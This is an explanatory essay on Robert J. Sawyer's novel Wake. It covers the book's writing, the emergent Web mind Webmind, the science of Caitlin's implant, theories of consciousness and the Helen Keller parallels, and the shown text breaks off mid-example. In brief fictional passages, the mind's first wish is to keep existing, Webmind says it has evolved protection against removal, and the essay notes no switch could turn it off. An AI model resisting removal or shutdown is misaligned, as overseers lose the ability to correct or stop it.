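# Robert J. Sawyer's novel Wake (2009) and the emergence of Webmind

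## How the book was written, and the story it tells (2003 to 2009)

*Wake* is a 2009 science fiction novel by the Canadian writer Robert J. Sawyer. In it, the World Wide Web becomes conscious, and a blind teenager, Caitlin Decter, finds and teaches the mind that forms there. It is the first book of a trilogy completed by *Watch* (2010) and *Wonder* (2011), all set in 2012. The American edition is titled *WWW: Wake*. Sawyer explains in *Title Changes* that the longer title was meant to keep readers from confusing the book with a young-adult novel also called *Wake*.

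The plot needs both the Internet and the Web, which are different things. The Internet is the worldwide network of computers and cables, along with the rules they use to exchange data. It carries everything in packets, which are small blocks of data with an address attached. The Web is one of the services that run over the Internet, and consists of the sites people visit and the links between them. Caitlin sees sites and links, but the mind she meets forms out of stray packets, without anyone building it. Sawyer explains its consciousness, meaning that it has any experience or awareness at all, by emergence, in which a whole system has a property that none of its parts has. For example, a traffic jam can creep backwards along a road on which every car is moving forwards.

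### The story

Caitlin is a fifteen-year-old mathematical prodigy who has been blind since birth. Her family has just moved from Austin, Texas, to Waterloo, Ontario, where her father Malcolm, a silent and undemonstrative physicist, works on quantum gravity. The opening chapters of Sawyer's *WWW* (2009) show her at her desk after her first day at a new school, blogging under the name Calculass. An email arrives from Masayuki Kuroda, a researcher in Tokyo who thinks he can give her some sight in one eye. She takes it for spam, and hears it only because her cat jumps into her lap and sets off the screen reader.

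Caitlin and her mother fly to Tokyo, and the operation seems to fail. Back in Waterloo, she begins to see the structure of the Web, an ability the novel calls websight. A mind is emerging in the background of that view. It has no language or name, and at first it doesn't know that anyone else exists. Later it connects by chance to Caitlin's device and sees whatever she sees. By then she is also gaining ordinary sight, and once she suspects that something is there, she sets out to teach it.

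A second thread, set in China, begins when Wen Yi, a potato farmer's fourteen-year-old son, leaves his feverish father to look for a doctor. The father has a virulent new bird flu. According to Sawyer's *Novel Synopsis* (2009), the government in Beijing has 10,000 peasants in Shanxi province killed to contain it, and cuts the country's telephones and Internet off from the rest of the world so that foreign accounts of the killing cannot reach its citizens. The cut also splits the forming mind in two, which speeds its growth. Hackers make holes in the barrier. One of them, a young dissident blogger called Sinanthropus online, gets word of the massacre out before the police arrest him. Sawyer told the online magazine Reactor in April 2009 that he had studied how Chinese bloggers write indirectly to get past the censors, and that Sinanthropus is the old genus name of Peking Man.

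The third thread follows Hobo, an accidental cross between a chimpanzee and a bonobo, who lives at a research institute in San Diego and uses sign language. Hobo talks by webcam with an orangutan in Miami, the first such call between species. He later paints a recognisable portrait of Shoshana Glick, a graduate student who works with him, and becomes the first ape to make a picture of something. The Georgia Zoo, his legal owner, wants him back in order to sterilise him, since both parent species are endangered and a hybrid could taint their bloodlines. His keepers put a video of him painting on YouTube to win the public over, but the zoo sues anyway. The keepers conclude that they were naïve to expect a welcome for a superior intelligence that had come about by accident. Sawyer plainly means the reader to think of Webmind as well.

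On Caitlin's sixteenth birthday, the mind reaches her by instant messenger. It has read a great deal, but nothing that describes anything like itself, and it asks her who it is. Caitlin asks Anna Bloom, an Internet cartographer in Israel, for a picture that might help. Bloom shows her the Earth as astronauts photographed it in the late 1960s and plays her the Apollo 8 crew's reading from Genesis on Christmas Eve 1968. Caitlin passes this on and tells the mind that it and humanity make up one small, fragile world. It names itself Webmind. She asks where they go from here, and it answers, "The only place we can go, Caitlin: into the future together."

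### From one novel to three

Sawyer had believed for some time that a network could become conscious on its own. In a speech from early 2002, he described Arthur C. Clarke's story "Dial F for Frankenstein", in which the world's telecommunications network grows more interconnected than a human brain and becomes conscious, and said, "I think Clarke is right." Neuroanthropology's *WWW* (2009) quotes the speech at length.

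Sawyer recorded the idea for the book in a journal entry for 10 January 2003, which he reproduced in *Finished with the WWW books* (2011). He had written 300 words on how to expand a short story, "Shed Skin", into a novel, and he wanted a second idea so he could seek a two-book contract. After a couple of hours he came up with "consciousness emerges on the World Wide Web." He acknowledged that it was "not completely original", with Clarke's story in mind, but a search turned up no book that had done it. In a 2011 interview, Locus' *Robert J. Sawyer*, he traced the idea to one-liners in popular science magazines about the Web soon having more interconnections than the brain.

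Sawyer wrote the novel's first words, "Cogito, ergo sum", on 5 November 2004 at a writers' retreat in Calgary. The narrator went on to prove its own existence from the fact that it was thinking. Sawyer printed the passage in *Five years of working on the WWW books* (2009) and noted that not one word of that draft survived. He probably dropped it because a mind that can follow Descartes is already mostly awake, and the published novel starts at a much earlier stage, with bare awareness and no sense of time.

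Sawyer's contract at that point was with the publisher Tor, for a single novel titled *Webmind*. He spent most of a year on it without making progress. Over lunch at a convention in Calgary in 2005, he told his editor, David G. Hartwell, and Tor's publisher, Tom Doherty, that the idea was too big for one book. He pitched them a different novel, *Rollback*, on the spot, and they agreed.

By August 2006 he was calling the project a trilogy. That month he attended Science Foo Camp, a gathering that O'Reilly Media sponsored at Google's headquarters in California, and offered a session on whether the Web might become conscious once it was complex enough. Sawyer writes in his report, *Science Foo* (2006), that he picked a room for eight people and more came than it could hold, including Google co-founder Larry Page, the futurist Esther Dyson and Stewart Brand of the Long Now Foundation. They received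 his ideas warmly.

Sawyer told Reactor that he had begun from "the received wisdom" that consciousness is inevitable in sufficiently complex systems, but that the more he read, the less he believed it. He kept throwing out large parts of the manuscript. In Science Fiction Musings' *Interview with Robert J. Sawyer* (2009), he said the book took four years, on and off, mostly because he had trouble believing that the Web was going to wake up. These doubts were a change from 2002, and they seem to be why the novel gives its mind a particular history, involving lost packets and a severed network, rather than relying on size alone.

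Much of the difficulty came from Sawyer's decision to show the AI's emergence "on-stage and in the first person". An artificial intelligence also comes into its own in William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), the novel that launched the cyberpunk movement, but in Sawyer's view the event happens off stage. He also thought that science fiction had spent 25 years in a future branching off from 1984, with streetwise youths in control of the networks, while the actual Web had filled up with ordinary people. His heroine therefore worries about her corduroys, deletes spam and posts to LiveJournal. He had treated advanced AI as dangerous in his earlier novels, and he wanted to see whether people could plausibly live alongside it.

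Caitlin was a challenge for Sawyer to write because, as he notes in *Author's Comment on Wake*, she is unlike him in being female, fifteen, a mathematical genius and blind. His one direct experience of blindness was six days at the age of twelve with both eyes bandaged after an injury, so he had six blind people read the book before publication. He has given conflicting accounts of whether he meant the book to reach young adults. He told Reactor that this "wasn't a conscious effort", but a year later, in a post on the same blog page as his *Canadians Sawyer and Wilson face off for Hugo Award for Best Novel* (2010), he wrote that appealing to both the adult and young adult markets had been "absolutely my intention". He wrote in *June 2009 events* that people would have accused him of inventing the novel's setting, Waterloo, because it has a leading physics institute, the makers of the BlackBerry,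 a Google office and Mennonite neighbours who reject high technology.

In the acknowledgements, Sawyer credits the name Webmind to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, author of *Creating Internet Intelligence*, but calls it only "the term introduced in the last chapter" to avoid spoiling the ending. Goertzel used the name for something people would have to engineer. He wrote that for the Web to become a mind, its components "must be made" into autonomous agents that recognise patterns. Sawyer kept the name, but in his novel Webmind emerges without anyone designing it. Goertzel was still more willing than Sawyer to believe that the real Internet could be conscious. Sawyer's *New Scientist on "The Unknown Internet"* (2009) quotes Goertzel as saying that the Internet "might already have a degree of consciousness".

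The magazine *Analog* serialized the novel in four parts, from its November 2008 issue to its March 2009 issue. Ace in the United States and Viking in Canada published the book in April 2009, and Gollancz published it in Britain that November. The novel won an Aurora Award, the Canadian prize for science fiction.

### The implant, and whether a brain could do this

Caitlin's eyes take in light, but her retinas encode it wrongly, so her brain cannot decode the signals. Kuroda's implant, which sits on her left optic nerve, picks up the garbled signals and beams them to a small computer that Caitlin carries and calls the eyePod. The eyePod corrects them and sends them back to the implant, which passes them along the nerve to her brain. The correction works from the start, but she still sees nothing.

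To find out why, Kuroda has the eyePod copy her retinal signals to his server in Tokyo in real time, and makes the link two-way so that he can send new software. When the first software arrives, Caitlin sees lights, colours and lines, which stay when she shuts her eyes and vanish when the connection closes. Data from the Web is reaching her brain through the implant. Kuroda then feeds her the raw output of Jagster, a fictional open-source search engine, and her view widens from a small part of the Web to the whole. She sees the physical world later, first as flashes of lightning during a storm and then, after another software patch, in full during a chemistry lesson.

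Kuroda theorizes that Caitlin has spent so much time online that her primary visual cortex, the first part of the brain's surface to receive signals from the eyes, has taken over navigating the Web ("co-opted" is the word used on Sawyer's page for *Wake*). Web data that reaches it therefore appears to her as sight.

The first half of this is well supported. In *Activation of the primary visual cortex by Braille reading in blind subjects* (1996), Sadato and colleagues scanned people who had been blind from early in life and found that the primary visual cortex was active as they read Braille. Navigation is even closer to Caitlin's case. In *Neural correlates of virtual route recognition in congenital blindness* (2010), Kupers and colleagues taught people blind from birth, and sighted people in blindfolds, to follow virtual routes with a device that turns images into faint electrical pulses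 on the tongue. Both groups learned to do it, but only the blind group used the visual cortex.

The second half is much shakier. A brain region can take on new work without producing anything visual. In *TMS of the occipital cortex induces tactile sensations in the fingers of blind Braille readers*, Ptito and colleagues (2008) applied magnetic pulses over the visual cortex. These pulses often make sighted people see flashes of light, but some of the blind readers felt touches on their fingers instead. Caitlin uses the Web through a screen reader and Braille display, so on this evidence she might hear or feel it rather than see it. It is also puzzling that she is blind because her brain cannot read signals in the wrong code, yet within moments it makes sense of raw Web traffic, which is not in any retinal code.

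More recent work has also made neuroscientists warier of the idea of a takeover. In *Against cortical reorganisation*, Makin and Krakauer (2023) reviewed the classic studies and argued that when a brain region appears to take on a new function, it is more likely strengthening abilities it already had. That could be compatible with a modest version of Kuroda's theory, since the visual cortex of a sighted person already contributes to navigation, but probably not with a cortex that remade itself for hyperlinks.

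The evidence better supports Sawyer's account of what happens once Caitlin can see the room she is in. Held and colleagues (2011), in *The newly sighted fail to match seen with felt*, tested five children and teenagers in India, aged 8 to 17, within 48 hours of operations that gave them sight after blindness from birth. Each handled or looked at a shape made from large toy blocks and then had to pick it out from a pair. They were right 92 per cent of the time when they used sight for both steps and 98 per cent when they used touch for both. They scored only 58 per cent, little better than guessing, when they had felt the shape and had to find it by sight. The group was small, but the gap is wide. Three of the five took the test again later and did far better, one after only five days.

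Caitlin first sees the classroom as a set of lines, which she works out are the edge of a lab bench. Held's results do not rule that out, because she knows where she is sitting and can reason her way to the answer. She cannot read print at first. Although she has known the alphabet by touch for years, she has to learn what the letters look like from a children's reading site. After the book came out, a reader wrote to Sawyer about a father, blind from birth, who gained his sight through a cataract operation in adulthood and spent his first month of vision learning such things as what a carrot looks like.

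## From first awareness to self-recognition: lost packets, a divided Web and Julian Jaynes

Caitlin knows what a lab bench is before she ever sees one, but the mind forming on the Web has no such knowledge to draw on. Sawyer told Reactor that imagining a consciousness in total sensory isolation, without programming or instincts, was "massively difficult", and that these scenes were a large part of why the book took so long.

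### From bare awareness to the mirror

The novel's first sentence is "Not darkness, for that implies an understanding of light." Sawyer rules out silence and loneliness on the same grounds, leaving only a faint awareness with no past or future. In the next passage, the awareness has no memory either, because nothing changes and there is nothing to remember. It fades in and out, almost disappears, and then has its first desire, to continue.

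The mind's wish to go on existing is odd, because we would expect such a wish to come from natural selection. Sawyer told the magazine Philosophy Now in 2010 that a machine that became self-aware spontaneously would have no "Darwinian engine" driving it, yet the mind has this wish before it has almost anything else.

The sameness ends when China cuts off its network. The mind feels shock and disorientation as it splits. A little data still gets through the hackers' holes, so each part encounters something that isn't itself. In Sawyer's synopsis, recognising this other thing leads the mind to realise that it exists. It also becomes aware of past, present and future, learns to count to three and begins to think abstractly. In Sawyer's *Watch* (2010), Webmind recalls this period as a time of "me and not me", with no overlap between them.

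When the Chinese government restores the connection, the two parts combine into one mind that is fully self-aware and much more intelligent. It learns to link to points around it, from which it receives large amounts of something it can't identify. After trying a huge number of them, it finds one that sometimes shows it a view of itself. This point is Caitlin's eyePod, which sends her view of the Web's structure back out over the Web, but the mind doesn't know what it has connected to.

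Through Caitlin's eyePod, the emerging mind sees lightning when she does, and later the chemistry classroom. The classroom shocks it by revealing that a second reality exists. The mind works out that objects there can move relative to one another, that an invisible force pulls them down, and that this reality is full of other living beings. It learns to recognise faces from the video of Hobo painting Shoshana, which lets it compare a woman with her portrait.

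The mind calls Caitlin "Prime". Since it sees the world from her position, it reasons that it will never see her face. Then she looks in a mirror, and it has to work out that the face belongs to the eye it is looking through. The standard test of self-recognition in animals, which the psychologist Gordon Gallup introduced in 1970, depends on a similar step. An animal passes if it uses a mirror to find a mark on its own body. The mind in the novel has no body to mark, so the face it identifies is Caitlin's.

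It tries to send the image to Caitlin, but nothing gets through until a static shock shuts down her eyePod. When she restarts it in the mode that receives data from the Web, she sees a flickering picture that she eventually recognises as herself in the mirror. Something on the Web is now showing her to herself, as she has often done for the Web.

### Packets that never expire

By then, Caitlin has already seen what the mind is made of, without knowing it. After the thunderstorm, the once featureless background of her websight is a vast grid of tiny pixels flicking between black and white. Kuroda thinks they may be cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change state step by step according to a fixed rule about their neighbours.

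The best-known example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970. Each cell is alive or dead and has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. A live cell survives to the next step if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and otherwise dies. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive. Here is what happens to a row of three live cells:

```
. . .        . # .        . . .
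# # #   →    . # .   →    # # #
. . .        . # .        . . .
```

The cells at the two ends have one live neighbour each, so they die. The middle cell has two and survives. The cells directly above and below the middle each touch all three live cells, so they come alive. The row has become a column, and by the same reasoning the column becomes a row again. This pattern is called a blinker, although the rule contains no instruction to blink. Other patterns travel across the grid, and mathematicians have proved that a large enough pattern can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can. If a mind is a kind of computation, then a cellular automaton could in principle run one.

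In the novel, the cells are packets. Caitlin, Kuroda and Anna Bloom theorize that the grid has something to do with lost packets that the network should have erased but hasn't. On the real Internet, every packet carries a counter called its "time to live" or, in the newer version of the Internet Protocol, its "hop limit". The sender sets it, often to 64 and never to more than 255. Each router, a machine that passes packets along, subtracts one and discards the packet if the counter reaches zero. Engineers included the counter because a routing mistake could otherwise make two routers send a packet back and forth indefinitely. If each hop takes ten milliseconds, a packet that starts at 64 is gone in about two-thirds of a second.

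Sawyer describes the mechanism more fully in *Webmind Says Hello*, a short story in Communications of the ACM written as an email from Webmind to the computer scientist Bill Joy. Webmind explains that the Internet contains billions of "mutant packets" whose counters never reach zero. Groups of these packets behave as cellular automata as their hop counts alternate between even and odd, and Webmind's consciousness arose from the patterns. It adds that hackers won't be able to remove the packets because it has already evolved some protection.

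This has two problems. First, a packet can't exempt itself from the count. The counter is only a number written in the packet, and the routers do the subtracting, so either a great many routers would have to be faulty or something would have to keep resetting the number along the way. The second problem is more serious. All the interesting behaviour in the Game of Life comes from cells being affected by their neighbours, but a hop count alternates between even and odd whatever the surrounding packets are doing. Real packets do affect one another when they queue at a busy router, which might have made a better starting point, but Sawyer doesn't use it in the email. In *Watch*, Webmind admits that nobody yet knows what rule its cells follow.

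The idea does work well as a plot device. Because the mind is in the traffic and not on any machine, the American government analysts who detect it in *Watch* can't trace it to a computer, and no single switch would turn it off.

### Jaynes and the divided Web

Soon after the two halves of the Web rejoin, Caitlin is reading a real book, *The Origin of Consciousness in the Breakdown of the Bicameral Mind* (1976) by the American psychologist Julian Jaynes. Jaynes argued that humans became conscious only about 3,000 years ago.

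Jaynes used "conscious" narrowly, to mean capable of introspection. In his view, a conscious person has an inner space in which they can picture themselves doing things, look back over their life and tell a story about it. He thought people can perceive, learn and solve problems without consciousness, much as a practised pianist plays without attending to each finger. He also thought that people build this inner space out of language, by metaphor. When they "see" the answer to a problem, or put a worry to the "back" of their minds, they apply words for the physical world to something that has no location. On this theory, a creature without language can't be conscious.

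Jaynes proposed that earlier people had a "bicameral", or two-chambered, mind. Habit governed their daily actions. When habit failed in a crisis, the right half of the brain produced commands, which people heard as the voice of a god or a chief. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Jaynes, Julian*, hearing a command meant obeying it. Jaynes took much of his evidence from Homer. In the *Iliad*, gods tell the heroes what to do, while the hero of the later *Odyssey* schemes, lies and doesn't always listen to the gods. Jaynes thought that between the two poems, the migrations and upheavals around 1000 BCE had overwhelmed this inflexible system, and people began to recognise the voices as their own thoughts.

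Hardly any scientists accept this history. According to the Encyclopedia, Jaynes's colleagues soon found that its neurological basis was fatally flawed. An online note, *Julian Jaynes* (1997), praises his account of what consciousness is and isn't, but finds the bicameral period implausible historically and biologically. It adds that the hypothesis "makes an excellent premise for science fiction".

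In a commentary for the Page 69 Test, a blog where authors discuss page 69 of their books, Sawyer explained how he had used Jaynes's theory. Page 69 of *Wake* describes the end of the bicameral mind. Sawyer wrote that the Chinese government splits the Web in two, and that a consciousness emerges when the parts reunite, "not unlike" what Jaynes says happened when the two hemispheres of the brain began "communicating effectively with each other". He gave the same account to fellow members of the Julian Jaynes Society in *New Science-Fiction Novel Features Julian Jaynes*, writing that the Web becomes conscious once the firewall comes down and the Web's components can be fully integrated.

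The parallel is loose. In Jaynes's theory, the hemispheres communicated all along, which is how the commands got across, and the breakdown was the voices' loss of authority. Sawyer's synopsis doesn't describe either half of the Web giving orders to the other. The timing also differs, because the mind in the synopsis realises that it exists while it is still divided.

That part of the story fits Caitlin's theory better than Jaynes's. In her Amazon review of his book, which Sawyer reproduces in *Sawyer to present keynote at Julian Jaynes conference*, she gives it five stars but can't think of a way to test his idea. She thinks instead that self-awareness "emerges when you realize that there's someone other than you". If she is right, the hackers' holes matter more than the reunion, because through them the mind first encounters someone other than itself.

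A bigger difficulty is that the reunited mind is fully self-aware without knowing a single word, which Jaynes's theory rules out. I think Sawyer's theory would be tidier if the mind gained consciousness in Jaynes's sense only later, when Caitlin teaches it to read, but that isn't how he describes the reunion.

 

In a 1981 review, the philosopher Ned Block raised a more basic objection, that Jaynes had confused consciousness with the concept of consciousness. If the *Iliad* has no words for an inner life, that may show that its audience had no concept of one, but not that they had no inner life. Blood circulated long before anyone had the idea of circulation. Daniel Dennett, a philosopher more sympathetic to Jaynes, replied in 1986 that some things do depend on their concepts. There could be no baseball without the concept of baseball, and consciousness in Jaynes's sense might be like that.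 In *Greek Zombies* (2006), Jan Sleutels also defended Jaynes. He examined from several philosophical positions the intuition that makes the theory seem absurd, and concluded that the idea of Greeks without consciousness deserves to be taken more seriously.

Block and Jaynes's defenders partly mean different things by "consciousness". Block's point is very strong if the word means experience, such as the feeling of pain, but much weaker if it means a self that tells its own story, which people could plausibly have had to invent. The opening of *Wake* describes experience without a self. Jaynes's theory does little to explain where experience comes from, so Sawyer needed another source for it.

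### Whether a network could be conscious

The usual answer is complexity, a premise Sawyer came to doubt while researching the book. The neuroscientist Christof Koch argued for it in Slate's *Could the Internet Ever “Wake Up”?* (2012). He multiplied the number of computers in the world by the number of transistors in each and got about 10^18, a thousand times the number of synapses (connections between nerve cells) in a human brain. Koch said the Internet could be conscious "in principle", and that it might already feel like something to be the Internet. He hadn't heard of Sawyer's trilogy, but he suggested that a conscious Internet might experience a large power failure as something like pain, which is close to what happens in *Wake* when China cuts off its network.

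In the same article, Sawyer sounded less doubtful than he had in 2009. He said the Internet would clearly surpass the brain in complexity at some point, and spoke of a "tipping point" after which people could do nothing about it.

Counting transistors is a poor argument, though, because a warehouse of unplugged computers has as many as the same machines on a network. Dennett told Slate that the connections in a brain are organised for specific purposes, and that a network designed for other purposes was "unlikely in the extreme" to be conscious. The physicist Sean Carroll pointed out that natural selection shaped brains over millions of generations, and saw nothing similar pushing the Internet towards consciousness. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, replying to Koch in Science 2.0's *Consciousness and Internet*, asked why ecosystems aren't conscious if complexity is all it takes.

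The neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski has offered a partial answer to Carroll, writing in Times Higher Education that the Internet's growth looks more like biological evolution than engineering. But engineers and users have selected for the delivery of data, and it is hard to see why that would favour awareness.

In a 2013 interview with Wired, which Melvin Carvalho quoted on a mailing list, Koch said that whether the Internet is more complex than a brain depends on how integrated it is, and noted that its computers connect only briefly, to exchange packets. He was drawing on integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004. The theory identifies consciousness with a quantity called phi, which measures how much more the parts of a system affect one another when it is whole than when it is cut at its weakest point. A digital camera's sensor has a million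 light detectors, but they work independently, so cutting the sensor in half removes no interaction between them and its phi is zero. According to the theory, when systems overlap, only the one with the highest phi is conscious.

This fits the plot of *Wake* better than Jaynes does. If China's network were completely cut off, phi for the whole Web would fall to zero, leaving at most two separate minds. A trickle of data through the barrier might let them affect each other without merging, and full reconnection could make them one. At that point in the novel, nobody adds computers to the Web, and only the connections between its parts change.

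The theory gives much less support to the idea that Webmind itself is conscious. Phi depends on the physical parts of a system, not on the program they run, and a pattern of packets is more like a program. The network as a whole would also have no experience if any machine on it, or even part of a machine, had a higher phi. This is likely because the links between machines are so thin compared with the wiring inside them. Koch has since put more weight on the first point. In *Proust among the Machines*, Koch (2019) expected machines with human-level intelligence in the coming decades, but in the subtitle of his book from the same year, *The Feeling of Life Itself*, he states that consciousness "can't be computed".

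Global workspace theory, its main rival, leaves more room for conscious machines. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed it in 1988, and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene later developed a version for the brain. According to the theory, many specialised processes run at once without consciousness, and information becomes conscious when it wins a competition for a small shared workspace, which broadcasts it to all the other processes. A machine with the right organisation could do this. The Internet mostly doesn't, because it carries each packet from one address to another and has no shared workspace for packets to compete over.

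An episode in Sawyer's sequel, *Watch*, suggests that Webmind might have such a stage. Webmind has only ever linked to one site at a time, but it forces itself to open two links, then three, then ten more. It begins to mix up facts, such as combining panda bears with civil disobedience, and then its sense of self dissolves. This is roughly what one would expect from the theory, because a workspace can hold only a little at once. It also means that, in the novel, more connections can make a mind less conscious.

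Neither theory is secure. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, a group of laboratories testing the two against each other, published results in Nature from 256 people who looked at images while researchers recorded their brain activity. The consortium didn't find the sustained synchrony at the back of the brain that integrated information theory predicts. It also found little of the burst of activity that the workspace theory predicts when an image disappears.

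Others expect that making the Internet conscious would take deliberate work. Francis Heylighen, a Brussels researcher whose views the Lifeboat Foundation has reposted, regards consciousness as an extra level of control over which processes get the most resources. He thinks it could turn the Internet into a network that constantly reorganises itself and fills gaps in its knowledge. One suggested way to encourage this is to require the network to monitor those gaps, which is closer to Goertzel's engineered Webmind than to Sawyer's accidental one.

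Sawyer told Philosophy Now that he had "a fondness" for a different theory, the view of the physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff that consciousness is quantum-mechanical, and he listed *Wake* among the novels in which he explores it. He was still discussing it in 2016, when Socrates interviewed him for *Robert J. Sawyer on Quantum Night*. Penrose and Hameroff locate consciousness in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. They propose that quantum states build up in these tubes and then collapse, and that each collapse is a moment of experience. Many physicists doubt that such states could last long enough in a warm, wet brain. In 2000 Max Tegmark calculated that they would break down within about a tenth of a trillionth of a second, though Hameroff and colleagues disputed the figure.

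Webmind's email to Bill Joy compares its packets to microtubules. The comparison has some basis, because Hameroff had earlier modelled microtubules as cellular automata. But Penrose turned to quantum physics because he believed no computation could produce a conscious mind. Packets on the Internet are ordinary digital data, and a cellular automaton made of them is a computation. If Penrose is right, Webmind could pass every test Caitlin's father sets it without being conscious.

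## From the alphabet to conversation: Helen Keller, the lessons and the measurements

Caitlin and her father run statistical tests on data from the background of the Web while the mind is learning to read, and its scores rise as the lessons go on. Sawyer modeled the lessons on those of Helen Keller, the American writer who lost her sight and hearing in infancy and learned language from her teacher, Annie Sullivan.

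### Keller's accounts of her early life

In *The Story of My Life* (1903), Keller writes that she could already say a few words when an illness left her deaf and blind at nineteen months. She kept one of them, "water", as the sound "wah-wah". Over the next five years she made up signs for what she wanted. For ice cream she mimed working the freezer and shivered. When she learned what keys were for, she locked her mother in the pantry and sat on the porch steps, laughing as she felt her mother pound on the door.

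Sullivan arrived in March 1887 and began spelling words into Keller's hand. Keller later called her copying of these movements "monkey-like imitation". *How Helen Keller used syntactic semantics to escape from a Chinese Room* (Rapaport, 2007) quotes letters from Sullivan that suggest Keller understood more than that. While spelling "card", Keller got as far as "c-a", remembered "cake" from the day before, and pushed Sullivan towards the door to fetch some. By 1 April she knew 25 nouns and four verbs, though she still had trouble with "mug" and "milk".

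On 5 April, Sullivan took Keller to the pump, had her hold a mug under the spout, and spelled "water" into her free hand as cold water ran over the other. Keller dropped the mug and stood still. She had realised that everything has a name. She then asked for the names of the ground, the pump and the trellis, and learned thirty new words within a few hours.

Keller made a stronger claim in a 1908 essay, "Before the Soul Dawn", whose title refers to the point at which she became a self. Before then, she wrote, "I did not know that I am." She had felt anger and desire, but she had never chosen anything or thought ahead. She wrote that consciousness came when she learned the meaning of "I" and "me", not at the pump. That may have been much later. According to *Helen Keller*, a University of Houston radio essay by John Lienhard, Keller called her younger self "Phantom" before language, "Helen"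 for the first two years of finger spelling, and "I" only from the age of nine.

The essay is hard to reconcile with the girl in Keller's autobiography, who locks the pantry, is jealous of her baby sister and rages because other people talk with their mouths and she can't. On a train to Baltimore, she has the "bright idea" of pulling beads off her aunt's cape to give her rag doll eyes. The essay attributes such behaviour to imitation and association, like that of an animal sheltering from rain. That might explain how she came to fold laundry, but giving the doll eyes seems planned. Nautilus' *My Personal Hero Helen Keller* also concludes from her writing that her mind was wide awake before the pump. But Keller had warned in the autobiography that in her earliest impressions "fact and fancy look alike".

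### Sawyer's Helen, and Leiber's

Sawyer told Reactor that the mind on the Web was his "Helen-analog", and that he wanted a young woman to be "my Annie". He said Sullivan was 21 at the breakthrough with Keller, though her 21st birthday was nine days later. Kara.Reviews' *Review of WWW* notes that Caitlin often refers to Keller's writing. Once Caitlin is sure that something is out there, she decides to do for it what Sullivan did for Keller. She is also motivated by her father, who won't look at her now that she can see. She has just learned that he is autistic, and in Sawyer's synopsis she hopes to reach the new mind even if she can't reach him.

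The novel's first page is very close to "Before the Soul Dawn". Keller conveys her early state mainly by listing what it lacked, and quotes lines by Byron that do the same: no stars, no earth, no time. Sawyer's opening is a similar list. He also knew a deaf-blind person well, his late friend Howard Miller, whom he first met online in 1992 and thanks in the novel's acknowledgements.

In the same acknowledgements, Sawyer thanks the philosopher Justin Leiber for a 1996 paper, "Helen Keller as Cognitive Scientist". He reproduces its abstract in *Helen Keller paper* (2013), where he calls it one of his inspirations for the trilogy. Leiber argued that Keller's case is uniquely valuable for studying isolation from language, because people recorded each stage of her development and she described it carefully herself. He thought cognitive scientists had yet to come to terms with this evidence, perhaps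 because of her legend. He blamed *The Miracle Worker*, William Gibson's (not the *Neuromancer* author's) "mythic and false" play.

In a passage Rapaport quotes, Leiber also defended Keller against the suspicion that she couldn't mean what she said and was "a sort of symbol-crunching language machine". He thought the suspicion showed an extreme prejudice against judging minds by conversation, since people held it even about a witty, multilingual graduate of a leading university who had a human brain.

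The careful records begin only with Sullivan's arrival, so they can't establish what Keller's mind was like before then. According to Lienhard, Leiber said in a 1992 lecture that without language Keller was also without consciousness "as we understand it". But Rapaport notes that in the 1996 paper Leiber credited her with some language both before her illness and immediately after it.

### The lessons

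The mind's first lessons are meant for Caitlin, who is practising print on a children's reading site. The mind sees what she sees and assumes that the site is for its benefit. Soon Caitlin notices odd visual noise in her view of the Web, and Kuroda finds the text APPLEBALLCATDOGEGGFROG in the data. The mind has sent back the site's words for the first six letters of the alphabet, without marking where one word ends and the next begins. It has copied them much as Keller copied "doll" with her fingers before she knew that words existed.

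Caitlin's next lesson uses something the mind already knows. Kuroda has found a way to save her websight as image files, and Caitlin uses one of them to teach the mind about websites, links and the transfer of information. The lesson leads it to grasp what words are for, in something like Keller's moment at the pump.

Rapaport's analysis of the pump suggests that the picture was a good choice. He argues that Keller could already connect particular words with particular things, and that she gained the concept of a name at the pump. She now knew that some things in her world stood for others. It helped that she was familiar with water, and that the word and the water both reached her through touch, one in each hand. The mind in the novel is just as familiar with links, which it has been making for some time, and it receives the whole lesson through Caitlin's eye.

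Kuroda nearly ends the lessons by accident. He is about to go home to Japan and, unaware of the mind, plans to turn off the eyePod's ability to receive data from the Web. Caitlin loses her temper, and he lets her keep the feature.

She then moves the mind on to text, without telling anyone. She begins with Cyc, a real database that sets out common sense for computers in statements such as "birds can usually fly". An online dictionary and Wikipedia come next, then Project Gutenberg, a free library of out-of-copyright books. In a passage quoted by Kara.Reviews, the mind absorbs more than 25,000 books in eight hours and calls this "an eternity".

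After all this reading, the mind still has to ask Caitlin "Who am I?" when they first exchange messages. Keller said she became conscious by learning what "I" meant. Webmind can already use the word correctly but doesn't know what sort of thing the word refers to in its own case.

### How far the parallel holds

Keller began her lessons with early experience of speech, which Webmind lacks. Language Hat's *Helen Keller* quotes William Calvin's suggestion that nineteen months of ordinary speech had probably prepared her brain for grammar. Her own description of the pump fits this: she felt "a thrill of returning thought", and Sullivan was spelling "water", a word Keller had kept from infancy as "wah-wah". Other isolated children have done much worse. In *Nature's Experiments, Society's Closures* (1997), Leiber compared Keller with Victor, the wild boy of Aveyron, and with Genie, who had no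 access to language from the age of two until her thirteenth year. Lienhard observes that Keller is the only language-deprived child in the psychological literature who did well.

Webmind has never heard speech, and it has neither a human brain nor a body whose needs it could express in signs. Sawyer acknowledged this gap, telling Reactor that he and Caitlin at least shared four billion years of evolutionary history. Yet even before it learns a word, Webmind is in some ways ahead of the child in "Before the Soul Dawn". It counts, reasons and wants to go on existing, whereas Keller wrote that she had no will and no fear of death. Sawyer borrowed the essay's mood for his opening, but the mind he then wrote is more like the girl with the key.

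Webmind also narrates the time before it had language in fluent English. Keller, too, had to describe her wordless years in words, and she explained that her early memories were "tactual", or stored as feelings in the body. She remembered that she had never wrinkled her forehead in thought. Webmind has no body, so it can't have remembered in this way. The best defence of its narration is probably that it is looking back after reading 25,000 books, in which case readers should treat its account with the same caution as Keller's.

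### What a Zipf plot can show

Kuroda and Caitlin's father make the first measurement before any of these lessons. They want to know whether the flickering grid behind the Web is random noise or contains information, so they draw a Zipf plot, named after the Harvard linguist George Zipf. They count how often each item in the data occurs, rank the items from most to least common, and plot count against rank on logarithmic scales.

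Suppose the commonest word in a book occurs 1,000 times, the next 500 times and the third 333 times:

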